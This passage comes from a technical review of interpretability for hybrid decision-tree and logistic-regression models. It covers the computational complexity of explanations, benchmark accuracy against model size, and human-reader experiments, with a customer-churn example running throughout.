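- If some facts stay fixed, how many combinations of the others keep the decision? With the plan fixed, three of the four combinations lead to churn. Researchers call this counting completions.
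- How much did each fact contribute? Shapley values, which come from game theory, are one way to divide the credit.

To compute Shapley values, imagine revealing the customer's facts one at a time, with the unrevealed ones drawn at random. Each fact gets credit for the change in the average prediction when it is revealed, and its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders. With n facts, the formula for fact i is

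φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · (v(S with i) − v(S))

where the sum runs over every set S of the other facts, |S| is the number of facts in S, and v(S) is the average prediction once the facts in S are known.

Suppose each fact is independently true for half of all customers. Five of the eight combinations lead to churn, so the average prediction is 0.625. Heavy use raises the prediction by 0.375 if it is the first fact considered, by 0.25 if it is the second and by nothing if it is the last. Its Shapley value is the average of these three increases, 0.208. Frequent calls and the plan get 0.083 each, and the three values add up to 0.375, the difference between 0.625 and the final prediction of 1.

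### Plain trees and plain linear models

Bassan and colleagues bring together the results for single models, including several that Barceló and colleagues had proved:

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| Smallest change | polynomial time | polynomial time |
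| Counting completions | polynomial time | #P-hard |
| Shapley values of the decision | polynomial time | #P-hard |

For a tree, most of these questions are easy because every case ends up in exactly one leaf. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) describes how to check whether a reason is sufficient. A computer removes the branches that contradict the fixed facts and checks whether all the remaining leaves have the same prediction. To count the completions with a given prediction, it adds up the combinations that reach each leaf with that prediction.

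Finding the smallest reason is harder because the reason has to rule out every leaf with the opposite prediction. In the example, two leaves predict that the customer will stay. Either the customer's plan or their heavy use rules out one, and either their frequent calls or their heavy use rules out the other. Heavy use rules out both, so it is enough on its own. A large tree may have hundreds of such leaves, and finding the fewest facts that rule them all out can take exponentially long.

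This also shows a weakness of explaining a tree's prediction by its path. The example customer's path tests the plan and then service calls, so it leaves out heavy use, which is the shortest explanation. A customer with the plan, few calls and heavy use passes through three tests, although heavy use alone decides the outcome. *On Explaining Decision Trees* proves that a path can be arbitrarily longer than a reason with no superfluous facts. A computer can find such a reason in polynomial time by trying to drop each fact in turn and checking whether the rest are still sufficient. The result may not be the shortest possible reason, but no fact can be dropped from it.

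In a linear model, each variable's effect on the sum is independent of the others. To check a reason, a computer sets every variable outside it to its least favourable value and tests whether the sum still gives the same decision. To find the smallest reason, it ranks the customer's facts by how much changing each one would move the sum against the decision, then keeps facts from the top of the list until they guarantee the decision. Changing facts in the same order until the decision flips gives the smallest change that reverses it.

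The leaves of a decision tree let a computer count many combinations at once, but a linear model has no leaves. Barceló and colleagues show that counting completions for a linear model is as hard as counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit, which is #P-hard. They therefore do not find either trees or linear models better overall.

### Deriving the results for combined models

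The results for the hybrid CART-Logit model and the logistic model tree follow from the published ones. Both combined models include plain trees and plain logistic regressions as special cases, as the formula with shared and separate slopes showed, so an algorithm that was fast for every combined model would also be fast for every tree and every logistic regression. Finding the smallest reason is therefore NP-hard for combined models, and counting completions and computing Shapley values of the decision are #P-hard.

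Checking a reason stays easy because a computer can treat each leaf separately:

1. Discard the leaves whose paths contradict the fixed facts.
2. In each remaining leaf, give the free variables the least favourable values that the path allows.
3. Compute the leaf's sum. The reason is sufficient if the decision survives in every leaf.

Consider a logistic model tree that splits on the international plan and has these log-odds of churn:

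- no plan: −2 + 3 × (heavy use) + 1 × (frequent calls);
- plan: −1 + 2 × (heavy use) + 2 × (frequent calls).

The combined model predicts churn when the log-odds are positive, and it makes the same eight decisions as the earlier tree. Heavy use is a sufficient reason for predicting churn, because the log-odds are 1 in both leaves even with frequent calls set to zero. Frequent calls alone are not a sufficient reason, because a light user with frequent calls but without the plan has log-odds of −1.

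To find the smallest change that flips the decision, the computer again works through the leaves. For each leaf, it first makes the changes needed to reach it. If these don't flip the decision, it changes more variables within the limits of the path, starting with the one that moves the sum furthest. For the customer with all three features, the sum is 3. Flipping the decision within the same leaf takes both lighter use and fewer calls, which bring the sum down to −1. Dropping the plan moves the customer to the other leaf, where lighter use also gives −1. The smallest change is therefore two features in either leaf.

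The steps also work for numerical variables, because the least favourable value is always at one end of the range the path allows. With eight leaves and 13 variables, checking a reason takes at most 104 multiplications.

Łapczyński's churn model gives a real example of the smallest change. With a cut-off of 0.5, the hybrid predicts that the customer described earlier, with 200 daytime minutes, one service call and no plans, will stay. At least three single changes would each reverse this prediction. One is taking the international plan. Another is making four service calls instead of one, which raises the probability of churn to 0.85. The third is using 247 daytime minutes instead of 200, which raises it to 0.73. All three move the customer to another leaf, so a search confined to the current leaf would miss them.

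A combined model thus has the harder of the two entries in every row of the table. In Barceló and colleagues' comparison, some questions are still easier to answer for a combined model than for a neural network, for which even checking a reason or finding the smallest change is hard. Finding the smallest reason is also harder for networks, assuming standard conjectures. Counting is #P-hard for both.

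### Why two linear models can be harder than eight

This derivation seems to conflict with a result by Bassan and colleagues, who prove that checking a reason and finding the smallest change are already hard for an ensemble of two linear models. They need five linear models to prove that finding the smallest reason moves up a further class of difficulty. A logistic model tree with eight leaves contains eight linear models, so these questions might seem hard for it too.

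In an ensemble, by contrast, every model votes on every case. Suppose a customer can choose any combination of three services, priced at 3, 5 and 9. One model predicts churn if the total is below 12, the other predicts churn if it is above 12, and a tie counts as churn. The ensemble then predicts that the customer will stay only if the total is exactly 12, as with the services priced at 3 and 9. With many services, deciding whether any combination has exactly a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

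In a logistic model tree (LMT), only one leaf's formula applies to each customer, so a computer never has to satisfy two formulas at once. This holds even though Landwehr and colleagues describe LMT's formulas as a committee of regressions, because the model adds the regressions' scores before making a decision, and a sum of linear formulas is also a linear formula.

This advantage depends on each split testing only one variable, as splits in CART and C4.5 normally do. If a split could test the total cost, a tree could send totals below 12 to a leaf that always predicts churn and the others to a leaf that predicts churn only above 12. The tree would then predict no churn only when the total is exactly 12, which recreates the subset-sum problem. *Explaining Multivariate Decision Trees*, by Carbonnel, Cooper and colleagues, shows that when splits test several variables, finding even one reason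 without superfluous facts is easy for some kinds of split and NP-hard for others.

PLTR doesn't have this advantage, because its short rules overlap. It is effectively a weighted vote among very small trees, and Bassan and colleagues show that limiting the size of the trees in a vote doesn't make the questions easy. The difficulty for PLTR comes from its rules for pairs of variables. The least favourable value of one variable can depend on the value of another, so a computer can't choose them separately. With linear terms and rules for pairs, finding the worst combination of values includes the maximum-cut problem, which is the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. That problem is NP-hard, so checking a reason and finding the smallest change are both hard for PLTR in the worst case. If the penalty leaves only a few rules, a computer can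 try every combination of them.

### Rounded coefficients

Counting completions in a linear model is hard only if the weights have many digits. Barceló and colleagues prove that the count takes polynomial time when the weights are small whole numbers. The computer adds one variable at a time and keeps a table of how many combinations produce each total. With 60 yes/no variables and weights from −10 to 10, there are at most 1,201 possible totals, so the computer makes about 72,000 updates instead of checking more than 10¹⁸ combinations.

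For a combined model, the computer can make such a table for each leaf and add up the counts, since no combination belongs to two leaves. If the variables are independent, it can also compute Shapley values of the decision this way, because computing them is then no harder than computing the model's average output, as Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*.

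The coefficients don't have to be coarse. Łapczyński's have three decimals, so multiplying them by 1,000 gives whole numbers. Sixty coefficients of at most 5 in absolute size would then give about 600,000 possible totals and 36 million updates, which a computer can still handle quickly. Numerical variables such as daytime minutes would also need rounding. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, recommend both kinds of simplification for models that add up one function per variable. Barceló and colleagues also show that a computer can approximate the count for a linear model in polynomial time without rounding. Although counting is listed as #P-hard, it should therefore rarely be a problem in practice for a combined model with a modest number of leaves.

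### Shapley values of the log-odds

Shapley values are easier to compute for the log-odds than for the decision. For a linear sum of independent variables, a variable's Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the customer's value and the average. This formula no longer applies once a threshold turns the sum into a decision.

Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression and for trees with numerical outputs if the variables are independent. They also note that the Shapley values of a sum of models are the sums of the individual models' Shapley values. The hybrid's log-odds are the sum of a linear part and a tree whose leaves contain the leaf coefficients, so its Shapley values are easy to compute.

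With separate slopes, the log-odds no longer divide into one tree and one linear part, but the average is still easy to compute:

average log-odds = Σ P(leaf t) · (aₜ + bₜ · average of x in leaf t)

Because the variables are independent, the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities for each variable on its path, and a computer can calculate the averages inside the leaf one variable at a time. Van den Broeck and colleagues' theorem therefore implies that computing the Shapley values of the log-odds also takes polynomial time for a logistic model tree.

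These values measure each feature's contribution to the log-odds, so they can differ from Shapley values of the decision. In the logistic model tree with two leaves, the log-odds are 3 for the customer with all three features and 0.5 on average. Heavy use contributes 1.125 of the difference, frequent calls 0.875 and the plan 0.5. Frequent calls and the plan had equal values for the decision because they were interchangeable. On the log-odds scale, frequent calls contribute more than the plan because their coefficient is positive in both leaves and larger in the leaf for customers with the plan.

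Most people would probably prefer an explanation of the probability, but that is also hard to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing Shapley values for a logistic regression's predicted probability is #P-hard, even if every combination of feature values is equally likely.

Assuming independence is also a serious limitation. Daytime minutes and daytime charge carry nearly the same information, but a calculation that treats them as independent will combine heavy use with a tiny charge. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that without this assumption, exact Shapley values can be hard to compute even for a model that only outputs one of its variables. They get a similar result when the calculation uses the actual combinations in a data set.

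*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) shows that another version, "interventional" Shapley values, can be computed in polynomial time for trees and linear regression, even under some distributions with dependent variables. The calculation fills in the unrevealed facts without regard to the revealed ones. It can still give a tiny value to a fact that the model uses heavily. A report that gives Shapley values for a combined model should therefore state which version it uses and whether the values explain the log-odds, the probability or the decision.

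### Fast for a computer, readable for a person

A question that is easy for a computer can be impractical for a person. Four of the five questions are easy for decision trees as a class, but nobody could check a reason by hand in a tree with 10,000 leaves. Conversely, counting is #P-hard for linear models in general, but anyone can list the eight combinations when a model has only three yes/no variables. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only the worst case and that its conclusions depend on the choice of questions.

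A correct answer may also be unhelpful. A sufficient reason must hold for every combination of the other variables, including combinations that never occur. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, report the common criticism that such reasons can be too long or uninformative. Researchers have therefore proposed reasons that preserve the decision with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent.

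These are harder to find, even in a plain tree, because adding a fact can lower the probability. In the three-feature example, the model predicts churn for a heavy user without the plan. With no facts fixed, 62.5 percent of combinations lead to churn, but fixing the absence of a plan lowers this to 50 percent. Dropping facts one at a time therefore no longer reliably finds a reason without superfluous facts. Finding such a reason is NP-hard for trees, and so also for the combined models.

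None of the five questions is about how much a variable changes the odds, although analysts usually fit a logistic regression to find that out. In the churn model, the published odds ratio for the international plan is misleading, and a computer can instantly replace it with the correct one for each leaf. Barceló and colleagues' approach can show that the correct answer is quick to compute, but not that a reader would know to ask for it.

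## Benchmark experiments on accuracy and model size

A combined model is harder to read than a plain tree or a plain logistic regression, so it should make up for this with better predictions. In Łapczyński's churn study, however, a plain tree was more accurate than the hybrid CART-Logit model. Researchers have tested model trees more widely, on dozens of public datasets. Many also report model size, usually as the number of leaves. This works for a plain tree but leaves out the models inside a model tree's leaves.

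### LMT on 36 datasets

Landwehr and colleagues tested LMT in 2005 on 36 public datasets with between 57 and 20,000 cases. They ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times on each dataset and compared the average accuracies with a t-test adjusted for the overlap between training samples. LMT was significantly more accurate than C4.5 on 16 datasets and than CART on 17. On eight datasets, it was significantly more accurate than a logistic regression fitted by the same round-by-round method. None of the three was significantly more accurate than LMT on any dataset.

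These figures overstate how useful the combination was. On about half the datasets, LMT pruned away the whole tree, leaving a single logistic regression. Landwehr and colleagues count 18 such datasets, defined as those with an average of fewer than 1.5 leaves, although 19 of the averages in their results are below that limit. Nine of LMT's 16 significant wins over C4.5 were on these datasets. Those nine wins are evidence that logistic regression can beat a tree, but not that combining the two is worthwhile.

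LMT significantly beat both C4.5 and logistic regression on only four of the 36 datasets:

| Dataset | Classes | LMT | Logistic regression | C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ionosphere (radar signals) | 2 | 93.0% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| vowel (spoken vowels) | 11 | 93.9% | 84.3% | 80.2% |
| pendigits (handwritten digits) | 10 | 98.6% | 95.5% | 96.5% |
| letter (printed letters) | 26 | 92.1% | 77.4% | 88.0% |

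The gains on vowel and letter are large. On the other four datasets where LMT significantly beat logistic regression, C4.5 came within half a percentage point of LMT or did slightly better. LMT's main strength in these tests was choosing reliably between a regression and a tree. That is useful to an analyst who doesn't know in advance which one suits the data, but the resulting model often barely combines the two.

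Some of the more restricted designs were also less accurate in the tests. LMT was significantly more accurate than LOTUS with one variable per leaf on six of 14 two-class datasets, and never significantly less accurate. On one heart disease dataset, LOTUS averaged 3.6 leaves and 77.6 percent accuracy, while LMT nearly always produced a single regression and reached 83.2 percent. A set of 100 boosted C4.5 trees, which vote on each case, was significantly more accurate than LMT on nine datasets and significantly less accurate on seven. On many of these datasets, LMT gave up little accuracy and produced a model that a person could at least write down, whereas 100 trees are too many for anyone to read.

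### When a regression replaces the tree

Landwehr and colleagues argue that a regression can be easier to understand than a tree. Their example is waveform, an artificial dataset with 40 variables, on which C4.5 builds a tree with almost 300 leaves. LMT builds no tree, only a logistic regression that uses about half the variables. They write that the variables' effect on the class is probably easier to see from "a logistic model with 20 parameters" than from the tree.

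The figure of 20 is the number of variables, but waveform has three classes, and LMT fits a formula for each. With 20 variables and an intercept in each formula, there can be up to 63 coefficients. The argument still holds against C4.5, whose tree has about 295 splits, but it is weaker against CART, whose tree has only 87 splits (88 leaves). The regression is also about ten percentage points more accurate than either tree, so there is little reason to prefer a tree here.

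Their breast cancer example is more convincing. After they converted the categories to yes/no variables, the data had 48 variables. A standard logistic regression gave sizeable coefficients to 38 of them and classified 67.8 percent of cases correctly. The round-by-round method kept two and reached 74.9 percent. Its formula for the class "no recurrence" is

F₁ = 0.53 + 1.07 × (at most two affected lymph nodes) − 1.32 × (malignancy of grade 3)

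where each bracket is 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is not. The log-odds are 2F₁, as in any two-class LMT formula. The model has only four possible predictions:

| Affected nodes | Malignancy | Probability of no recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| at most two | grade 1 or 2 | 0.96 |
| at most two | grade 3 | 0.64 |
| more than two | grade 1 or 2 | 0.74 |
| more than two | grade 3 | 0.17 |

Anyone can check this model completely, and it could equally well be written as a four-leaf tree. Here, selecting variables improved both accuracy and readability.

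### Counting leaves and counting coefficients

On the letter dataset, LMT averages about 42 leaves and CART about 1,126. By leaf count, LMT's model is 27 times smaller. But each leaf needs a formula for each of the 26 classes, and each formula can have an intercept and 16 coefficients. That allows up to

42 × 26 × 17 = 18,564

coefficients. The 26 formulas in a leaf always add up to zero, so one of them follows from the others, but this still leaves 17,850 independent numbers. Variable selection probably doesn't help much either. When Landwehr and colleagues fitted a single regression to these data, it used all 16 variables.

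Working out one prediction by hand is also harder with LMT. In a balanced tree with 1,126 leaves, a reader would make about ten comparisons and then read off the predicted letter. With LMT, they would make about five comparisons and then 416 multiplications.

The single regression used every variable on three other datasets with only numerical variables: balance-scale, vehicle and pendigits. With leaf counts rounded to whole numbers, the models compare as follows:

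| Dataset | LMT leaves | CART leaves | LMT coefficients, at most | CART splits | LMT accuracy | CART accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| balance-scale | 5 | 44 | 75 | 43 | 89.7% | 78.1% |
| vehicle | 3 | 61 | 228 | 60 | 83.0% | 72.4% |
| pendigits | 11 | 183 | 1,870 | 182 | 98.6% | 96.4% |
| letter | 42 | 1,126 | 18,564 | 1,125 | 92.1% | 87.6% |

LMT has far fewer leaves than CART on all four datasets, but it may have more coefficients than CART has splits. Comparing coefficients with splits is a little unfair to LMT, because each split involves both a variable and a threshold, and each leaf of a CART tree has a label.

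Raymaekers and colleagues had to put a price on splits and slopes when they designed PILOT, their model tree for continuous outcomes. At each node, PILOT chooses the model with the lowest value of

n·log(RSS/n) + v·log(n)

where n is the number of cases, RSS is the sum of squared errors and v is the complexity of the model. A constant has a complexity of 1 and a straight line 2. A split into two constants has 5, because each constant counts 1 and the jump between them counts 3. A split into two separate lines has 7.

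Applying the same weights to the table, with 3 for each split and 1 for each coefficient or CART label, gives sizes of 87 for LMT and 173 for CART on balance-scale. On vehicle, the sizes are nearly equal, at 234 and 241. LMT is larger on pendigits (1,900 to 729) and much larger on letter (18,687 to 4,501). The result depends heavily on the number of classes. Raymaekers and colleagues chose these weights to stop PILOT from fitting noise, so they don't measure reading time.

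The reported depth of a PILOT tree can also understate its complexity. The algorithm can fit several straight lines in a row at the same node without splitting, and these fits don't increase the reported depth. A tree with a reported depth of one may thus contain a regression on many variables.

In tests on 20 datasets, PILOT had a lower squared error than CART on 17 datasets and a lower squared error than M5 on 15. But ridge regression, a penalised linear model without splits, did better than PILOT on eight datasets. As with LMT, a linear model without a tree was enough for a large share of the datasets.

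Some algorithms count coefficients while they grow the tree. Haug, Broelemann and Kasneci (2022), in *Dynamic Model Tree for Interpretable Data Stream Learning*, describe a logistic model tree for data that keep arriving, such as card transactions. It updates its regressions with each new batch and can add or remove splits as patterns change. A new split must raise the log-likelihood by at least

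k − log(ε)

where k is the number of coefficients in one node's regression and ε is a small number that the analyst chooses. With 13 variables, an intercept and ε = 10⁻⁷, the required gain is about 30. With the 442 coefficients that a leaf can have on the letter data, it would be about 458. The rule makes a split more expensive when it would create more coefficients for a reader to check.

Haug and colleagues also want readers to be able to follow changes in the model over time. The tree should replace a branch only because of a change in how well it fits the data. Their method had the highest average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on 13 data streams, at 0.78. They assume that a smaller model is easier to interpret, and they measure size by coefficients for linear models and by splits or depth for trees. A model tree has both coefficients and splits, so it can shrink on one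 measure while growing on the other.

The number of leaves also depends on the amount of data. Landwehr and colleagues generated samples of 25 to 12,800 cases from one artificial formula with three linear effects and one curved effect. With up to 100 cases, LMT was about as accurate as plain logistic regression. It began to build sizeable trees at around 200 cases, and both its trees and those of C4.5 kept growing with the sample size. Because the formula stayed the same, a larger tree does not prove that the underlying relationship is more complicated. LMT needed about half as many cases as C4.5 to reach the same accuracy.

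### Optimal model trees with at most four leaves

CART, C4.5 and LMT choose one split at a time and never revise it, which can make a tree larger than necessary. In *Experiments with Optimal Model Trees*, Roselli and Frank (2025) tested whether choosing all splits and leaf formulas together gives smaller trees. They used a solver for mixed-integer linear programming, a general method for problems that combine yes/no choices with continuous numbers. The solver minimises the size of the coefficients plus a penalty for errors, so it can set unneeded coefficients to zero.

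The leaves of these trees contain linear support vector machines instead of logistic regressions. A support vector machine also computes a weighted sum of the variables, but it uses the sum only to choose a class. It gives no probability, so its coefficients can't be turned into odds ratios.

Roselli and Frank used 25 classification datasets and limited the optimal trees to three splits, and therefore four leaves. They divided each dataset into training and test data in 30 different ways. Averaging their results over the 25 datasets gives:

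| Model | Average accuracy | Average number of leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal tree with a fixed class in each leaf | 68.1% | 2.7 |
| Optimal model tree | 78.9% | 2.6 |
| Model tree found by a faster local search | 80.2% | 10.3 |
| LMT | 79.8% | 9.8 |
| CART | 79.9% | 36.7 |

With so few leaves, linear formulas raise the average accuracy by almost 11 percentage points. The optimal model trees have about a quarter as many leaves as LMT and are nearly as accurate, though LMT was more accurate on 19 of the 25 datasets.

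More surprisingly, LMT did no better than CART. Each was more accurate on 12 datasets, and they tied on one. In 2005, LMT had been ahead of CART on 30 of 36 datasets. The difference is probably partly because Roselli and Frank looked for datasets on which LMT builds a real tree. In the 2005 tests, LMT was ahead of CART on only 12 of the 17 such datasets, compared with 18 of the 19 where it was essentially a plain regression. The averages are also sensitive to single datasets. Without one called Parity, on which CART grew 248 leaves, LMT would be half a point ahead.

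Roselli and Frank describe their trees as "small and, therefore, interpretable" because they have at most four leaves. Elsewhere they write more cautiously that interpretability also depends on the number of variables and on how many coefficients are zero. They report the number of leaves but not the number of coefficients. Two of their datasets show how much the number of coefficients matters.

The first dataset, banana, has two classes and at most three input variables. A single support vector machine classifies only 55.2 percent of cases correctly, and an optimal tree without formulas classifies 71.4 percent correctly. The optimal model tree reaches 88.0 percent with four leaves, while CART reaches 89.1 percent with 52 leaves. Four formulas with up to three variables have at most 16 coefficients, so the model tree is smaller than CART's by any reasonable count. Neither a linear model nor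 a small tree comes close to this accuracy on its own, so the model tree needs both parts.

The second is the glass dataset, which has nine variables and seven types of glass. The optimal model tree averages three leaves, but each leaf has seven formulas, so the tree can have up to 210 coefficients. CART's tree has 14 leaves, or 13 splits, and is more accurate (68.1 percent versus 65.8 percent). Most people who had to check one of these models would surely choose CART's.

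The "optimal" trees with two or three splits may not be optimal. The solver usually found the best tree with one split within the one-hour limit, but with two or three splits it ran out of time on almost every dataset, so Roselli and Frank used the best tree it had found by then.

In one of their additional experiments, they predicted the fuel consumption of cars and allowed splits only on the number of cylinders, the model and the origin. The regression formulas in the leaves could use only engine displacement, horsepower, weight and acceleration. Because no variable was used for both splitting and regression, a reader can interpret the coefficient for a car's weight in the usual way.

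The restricted tree was also more accurate. Its total absolute error was 33 percent of the error from always predicting the average, compared with 39 percent for the original optimal model tree. The restriction made the search faster, so Roselli and Frank could try up to seven splits instead of three. The new trees averaged 6.9 leaves, and the extra leaves may explain some or all of the gain. Even so, the result is evidence that the restriction does not have to reduce accuracy.

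### When a simple model misleads its reader

All of these counts treat a model with fewer parts as easier to understand. But a reader usually wants to learn about the customers or patients as well as the formula, and a simple model that fits badly can misrepresent those people.

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) compared two kinds of model using health data on 14,407 people and 79 variables. They kept the real variables but simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index (BMI). They then gradually changed the effect of BMI from a straight line to a U-shaped curve. At each step, they fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which removes variables that add little, and gradient boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees.

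When the effect of BMI was nearly linear, the logistic regression predicted better than the boosted trees. As the effect became more curved, the regression's accuracy fell. It also gave increasing weight to variables that had no effect on the outcome, so a reader of its coefficients would have concluded that these variables mattered. These problems began when the effect was only moderately curved.

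The likely reason is that a single slope can't represent a risk that is high at both ends of the BMI scale. Some of the other 77 variables are probably related to being very thin or very heavy, so the regression can use them to correct part of the error. The lasso penalty doesn't prevent this, because these variables improve the predictions of a regression that has no curve for BMI.

Lundberg and colleagues conclude that boosted trees can be more interpretable than an equally accurate linear model. They use "interpretable" in a different sense from simulatability, since nobody can work through hundreds of trees by hand, and they rely on Shapley values to explain the trees. They show that the boosted trees represent the true causes of the simulated outcome more faithfully than the regression's coefficients do, although the regression is easier to calculate.

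They did not test combined models, but the finding supports one of the arguments for them. A logistic model tree that split near the bottom of the U could fit a falling slope for BMI on one side and a rising slope on the other, so it would have less need for irrelevant variables. In the hybrid, leaf indicators for low and high BMI could also capture some of the U shape. This works only if the tree splits near the bottom of the curve, which LMT did not do in the polynomial-noise example.

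The finding also makes LMT's results harder to interpret when it prunes its tree to a single regression. Even a short regression formula that predicts as well as a more flexible model can give weight to the wrong variables. Before interpreting the coefficients, an analyst should plot the regression's errors against each important variable. If the model underestimates risk at both ends of the BMI scale, refitting it with a curve or a split for BMI will show which other coefficients were only compensating for the missing term.

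## Experiments with human readers

Nobody appears to have published an experiment with human readers of hybrid CART-Logit models or logistic model trees. Claims that these models are easy or hard to read are therefore untested, as is the assumption that fewer leaves or coefficients make them easier. But researchers have tested people on decision trees, logistic regressions and linear models with visible coefficients. Depending on the task, participants had to work out a model's output, say what would change it, or notice that it was wrong. The results differ enough between these tasks that a single conclusion about readability would be misleading.

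### Tables, rules and trees

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, measured the accuracy, time and confidence of business students who had never used any of these formats. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement and judged whether two models were equivalent. According to Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, the results favoured "single-hit" decision tables, in which exactly one entry applies to each case. Each case also reaches exactly one leaf of a tree, so this property can't explain why the tables did better than the trees. The layout probably helped, which is a reason to present a hybrid's effects leaf by leaf in a table.

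Piltaver and colleagues tested decision trees with 69 computing researchers, staff and students, 52 of whom finished all the tasks. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into seven classes, such as mammals and birds.

| Task | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Say which features must change, stay the same or don't matter for the animal to land in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
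| Check a statement against the tree | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Find the unusual feature of a few animals in a class | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

The depth of the leaf that people needed for their answer mattered most. In the classification task, a deeper leaf significantly increased the answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons but had no effect on accuracy. When people rated the difficulty of a whole tree, the number of leaves mattered more. Across 11 trees, its correlation with the average rating was 0.97, compared with 0.57 for the tree's depth. A logistic model tree usually has fewer leaves than an ordinary tree, so its diagram should be easier to take in. The study can't show whether the formulas in the leaves would cancel out this advantage.

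Experience made little difference on the simplest task but a large difference on the harder ones. When asked what would change a classification, data-mining experts were right 96 percent of the time and students 83 percent. On the questions about unusual features, the experts scored 89 percent and the students 64 percent. All the participants had some background in computing, so a call-centre manager might score lower.

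Piltaver and colleagues also asked people to compare two drawings of the same tree, one with meaningful names and one with meaningless ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, the preference for meaningful names averaged 1.54. This suggests that Łapczyński's table of coefficients could easily be improved by describing each leaf in words. The table labels the leaf indicators "leaf ID 5", "leaf ID 6" and "leaf ID 7", so a reader has to go back to the diagram to find out that leaf 5 means few daytime minutes and many service calls.

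### Working out the output

Of these experiments, only the one in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) compared trees directly with logistic regressions. The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The models used two, three or five variables with names such as "a" and "b", and their output was always yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time.

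For the logistic regression, people filled in a worksheet. They multiplied each value by its coefficient, added up the products and used a search engine to calculate the probability from the sum. They then had to give the model's output for a slightly different case without a new worksheet.

| Model | First case correct | Changed case correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
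| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did significantly better with trees than with logistic regressions on both tasks. In the first case, their results with logistic regression and the neural network did not differ significantly, perhaps because both came with the same kind of worksheet. Even with step-by-step instructions, more than a third of people got the wrong output for a logistic regression with at most five variables.

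The 77 percent for trees is far below the 97.6 percent that Piltaver and colleagues found. Slack and colleagues did not limit the depth of their trees, and one of their examples requires ten tests for a single case. Their participants also came from the general public and had no familiar subject, such as animals, to help them. A small tree with clear labels is therefore probably easier to follow than the trees in their study.

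More visible coefficients can make a model's output harder to guess. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a linear regression. It used either two or eight variables, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. The researchers constrained the two versions to predict the same prices for the ordinary apartments in the test, so only the presentation differed. Before seeing each prediction, people guessed what it would be. The average errors were:

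| | Two variables | Eight variables |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients visible | $132,000 | $261,000 |
| Coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $239,000 |

Seeing two coefficients helped people a lot, but people who saw eight did worse than people who saw none. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the national median, gave the same pattern. These errors show that printing a list of coefficients doesn't guarantee that readers can use it. The participants were guessing without a worksheet, so their errors don't measure how well people can calculate.

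The coefficient for the total number of rooms, one of the eight, was negative because the model already counted bedrooms and bathrooms separately. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken this for an error. The hybrid's positive coefficient for leaf 5, where customers churn about as often as in the reference leaf, could confuse readers in the same way.

### Saying what would change the output

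The second task in Slack and colleagues' experiment comes closer to the questions that customers and managers ask. With a tree or a logistic regression, people did about as well on the changed case as on the first one, but with the neural network they did no better than guessing. The answer was only yes or no, though, and a manager would often want to know how much the probability changes.

Dervovic and colleagues tested whether 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan could predict how a logistic regression's output changes when one variable changes. Each regression had only two variables. Participants saw the coefficients, a case with its predicted probability, and a new value for one variable. They usually knew whether the probability would go up or down. When they had to choose its approximate change from 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, they most often answered "don't know". Wrong answers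 were the next most common, and few answers were correct.

The test was somewhat unfair to logistic regression, because participants didn't know what kind of model they had. Someone who knows the formula and has a calculator could work out the exact answer. Still, the result shows that the coefficients alone give even specialists little sense of probabilities.

Dervovic and colleagues also tested a remedy that replaces the S-shaped curve between log-odds and probability with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1. Dividing a coefficient by about 5.2 then gives the change in probability. With this version, most answers about the size of the change were correct, and the 95 percent interval for its advantage was 23 to 50 percentage points. However, the straight line turns probabilities below about 0.07 into 0 and those above about 0.93 into 1.

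The same straight-line approximation makes the hybrid's log-odds easier to read, but it works only if the reader starts from the right change in log-odds. For the churn customer with 200 daytime minutes and one service call, taking the international plan adds 2.976 to the log-odds. Dividing by 5.2 gives a rise of 0.57 in the probability, close to the exact rise of 0.62. A reader who instead divides the plan's published coefficient of 1.205 gets only 0.23, because that coefficient leaves out the effect of the customer moving to another leaf.

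No experiment has measured how often people make that second mistake. Participants in Dervovic and colleagues' study could change one variable while holding the other fixed, which a hybrid's leaf indicators don't allow. Although it is only one example, Łapczyński's interpretation of his own odds ratios suggests that the mistake is easy to make.

### Noticing a wrong prediction

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected visible coefficients to help people catch the model's mistakes. To test this, they made up a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment much too high. People then estimated the price themselves.

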